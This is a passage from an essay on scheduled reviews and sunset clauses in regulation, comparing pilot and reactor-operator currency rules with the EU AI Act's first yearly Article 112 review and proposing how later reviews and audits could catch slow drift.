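This is the clearest case here of a scheduled review finding what incident reports had missed. It worked partly because inspectors took new measurements. A reviewer who had read only the plant's incident log would have had no reason to look at those pipes. We can't tell from one success how many defects such reviews miss, and ten years would be too long to leave a fast-growing crack undetected, so operators also inspect important parts between reviews.

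### Permissions that lapse without practice

Some professions apply a kind of sunset clause to individuals. Gan and Gan describe American rules that bar an airline pilot from serving unless she has made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. If he falls short, he must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming.

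Both rules apply whether or not anyone notices that skill is fading. But a count of landings doesn't show how well a pilot flies or how much of each flight she spent on autopilot. Seven 8-hour shifts total 56 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time worker's quarter, and an operator could spend all of them watching a plant run normally. The reactor rules address this by also requiring an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

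A hospital could combine the two requirements by having each radiologist read 50 scans a quarter without software and pass an annual test on scans with known answers. A radiologist who fell short could keep working with the software but could not cover an outage until she had retrained. This would be easier to enforce than suspending her, and it would restrict only the work that depends on the skill she had lost.

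### How a review becomes a formality

Footnotes to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* describe a rule under which regulations expire after seven years unless the agency certifies that it has reviewed them. Legislators do not specifically review the regulations unless a committee member asks, so an agency can otherwise renew all its rules with a letter. Baugus and Bose suggest that sunset reviews may also let politicians claim to be holding government to account, whatever the reviews achieve.

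An independent reviewer would be less likely to approve everything, particularly if her budget didn't depend on the agency and she had to publish her evidence before the decision. She could still be captured over time. Lobbyists who know the review date can concentrate their efforts around it, and a reviewer who spends years on one industry may come to share its view of what is normal. Texas at least separates the agency's own evaluation from the commission's, so legislators can see where the two disagree.

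An independent reviewer can also miss a slow decline if she compares results only with those of the last review. The radiologists' score falls 1% a quarter, or 11.4% over the three years between reviews. A reviewer who tolerated a 15% drop from the previous review's score would approve it every time. If her mandate required her to use the original score, she would find a 21.4% drop at the second review. The legislation should therefore specify the baseline for comparison.

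Sunset clauses can also end rules that most people want to keep. A federal programme requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not vote in time to renew it, although the House had approved the renewal almost unanimously. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting sunset clauses on permissions and exceptions rather than protections. For example, the FAA could have set an expiry date for each of the 737's exceptions to current regulations, so that Boeing would have had to justify the exception again for the next version.

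The consequence of missing a review deadline needs to be milder than a shutdown, or nobody will enforce it. If a review of the radiologists was late, the hospital could keep its existing arrangements but could not cut practice sessions any further until the review was complete. The hospital would then have a reason to help the reviewer finish on time.

### The first yearly review of the EU's AI Act

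The EU's AI Act relies on scheduled reassessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess every year whether to change the lists of prohibited AI practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider wider changes, such as adding whole new areas to the high-risk list. An evaluation of the entire Act is due by August 2029, also on a four-year cycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

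The European Commission completed the first yearly review on 20 May 2026. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on meetings with member states, 547 responses to a consultation, and 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD compiles mostly from news reports. Nearly half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission set aside hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm and examined about 30% of the incidents in detail.

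The review identified one potential gap in the prohibitions: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Seven weeks later the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that bans both. The review wasn't the only reason for the bans, because Grok's users had already produced enormous numbers of such images.

The review was less suited to slow-building harms. One member state had raised concerns about AI for personalised learning. The Commission concluded that systems for independent study mostly posed less risk than those already on the list, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. But such a system could make students learn a little more slowly without causing an incident, and Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment suggests AI help might have that effect. A review held on a fixed date can miss the same harms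 as an incident rule if the reviewer relies on incidents for evidence.

The consultation partly made up for this. A member state and several other respondents raised concerns about chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support, and some respondents named addictive design. The Commission decided to monitor both but did not say what level of harm would lead it to act, so the next reviewer will have no limits to check these concerns against.

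### What the Omnibus does to later reviews

The Omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk rules because, according to its final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

The delay also leaves later reviewers with less evidence. Under the original start date of August 2026, the Commission would have had two years of experience with the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring before its wider review in August 2028. Those rules now start in December 2027, eight months before the review, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on the day the review is due. The Commission said in its first report that it needed practical experience to judge the high-risk rules, and it may well reach the same conclusion in 2028.

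Harm can be measured before the rules apply. Surveying chatbot users or testing students now would provide a more useful baseline because the results would predate the rules.

### Whether a year is short enough

The Commission's first review covered incidents only up to 31 May 2025, so its evidence was almost a year old when the report appeared. If later reviews take as long, the evidence in the latest one will always be between one and two years old.

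A year's gap between reviews would matter little for a skill that fades by 4% a year, provided the reviewer used a fixed baseline. It matters more for a change as fast as the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research, which could have happened entirely between two reviews.

Many airline maintenance inspections fall due after a set number of months or flying hours, whichever comes first. A regulator could similarly review a chatbot every year or whenever its number of users doubled. The regulator and the company would agree more easily on the number of users than on whether a harm had become abnormal, though the regulator would need to define "user" in advance.

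Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits instead. How well they detect drift will depend on what the auditor compares. If she checks only whether a developer followed its current safety policy, the developer could drop a commitment the month before the audit and still pass. She could instead compare the current policy with the first one she audited and list every requirement the developer has since relaxed, with the date and the reason given.

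Full reviews are too slow and expensive to hold every few months, since the EU's review involved holding a six-week consultation and classifying thousands of incidents. But the Commission could update the figures every quarter and leave the consultation and the decisions about the lists to the yearly review.
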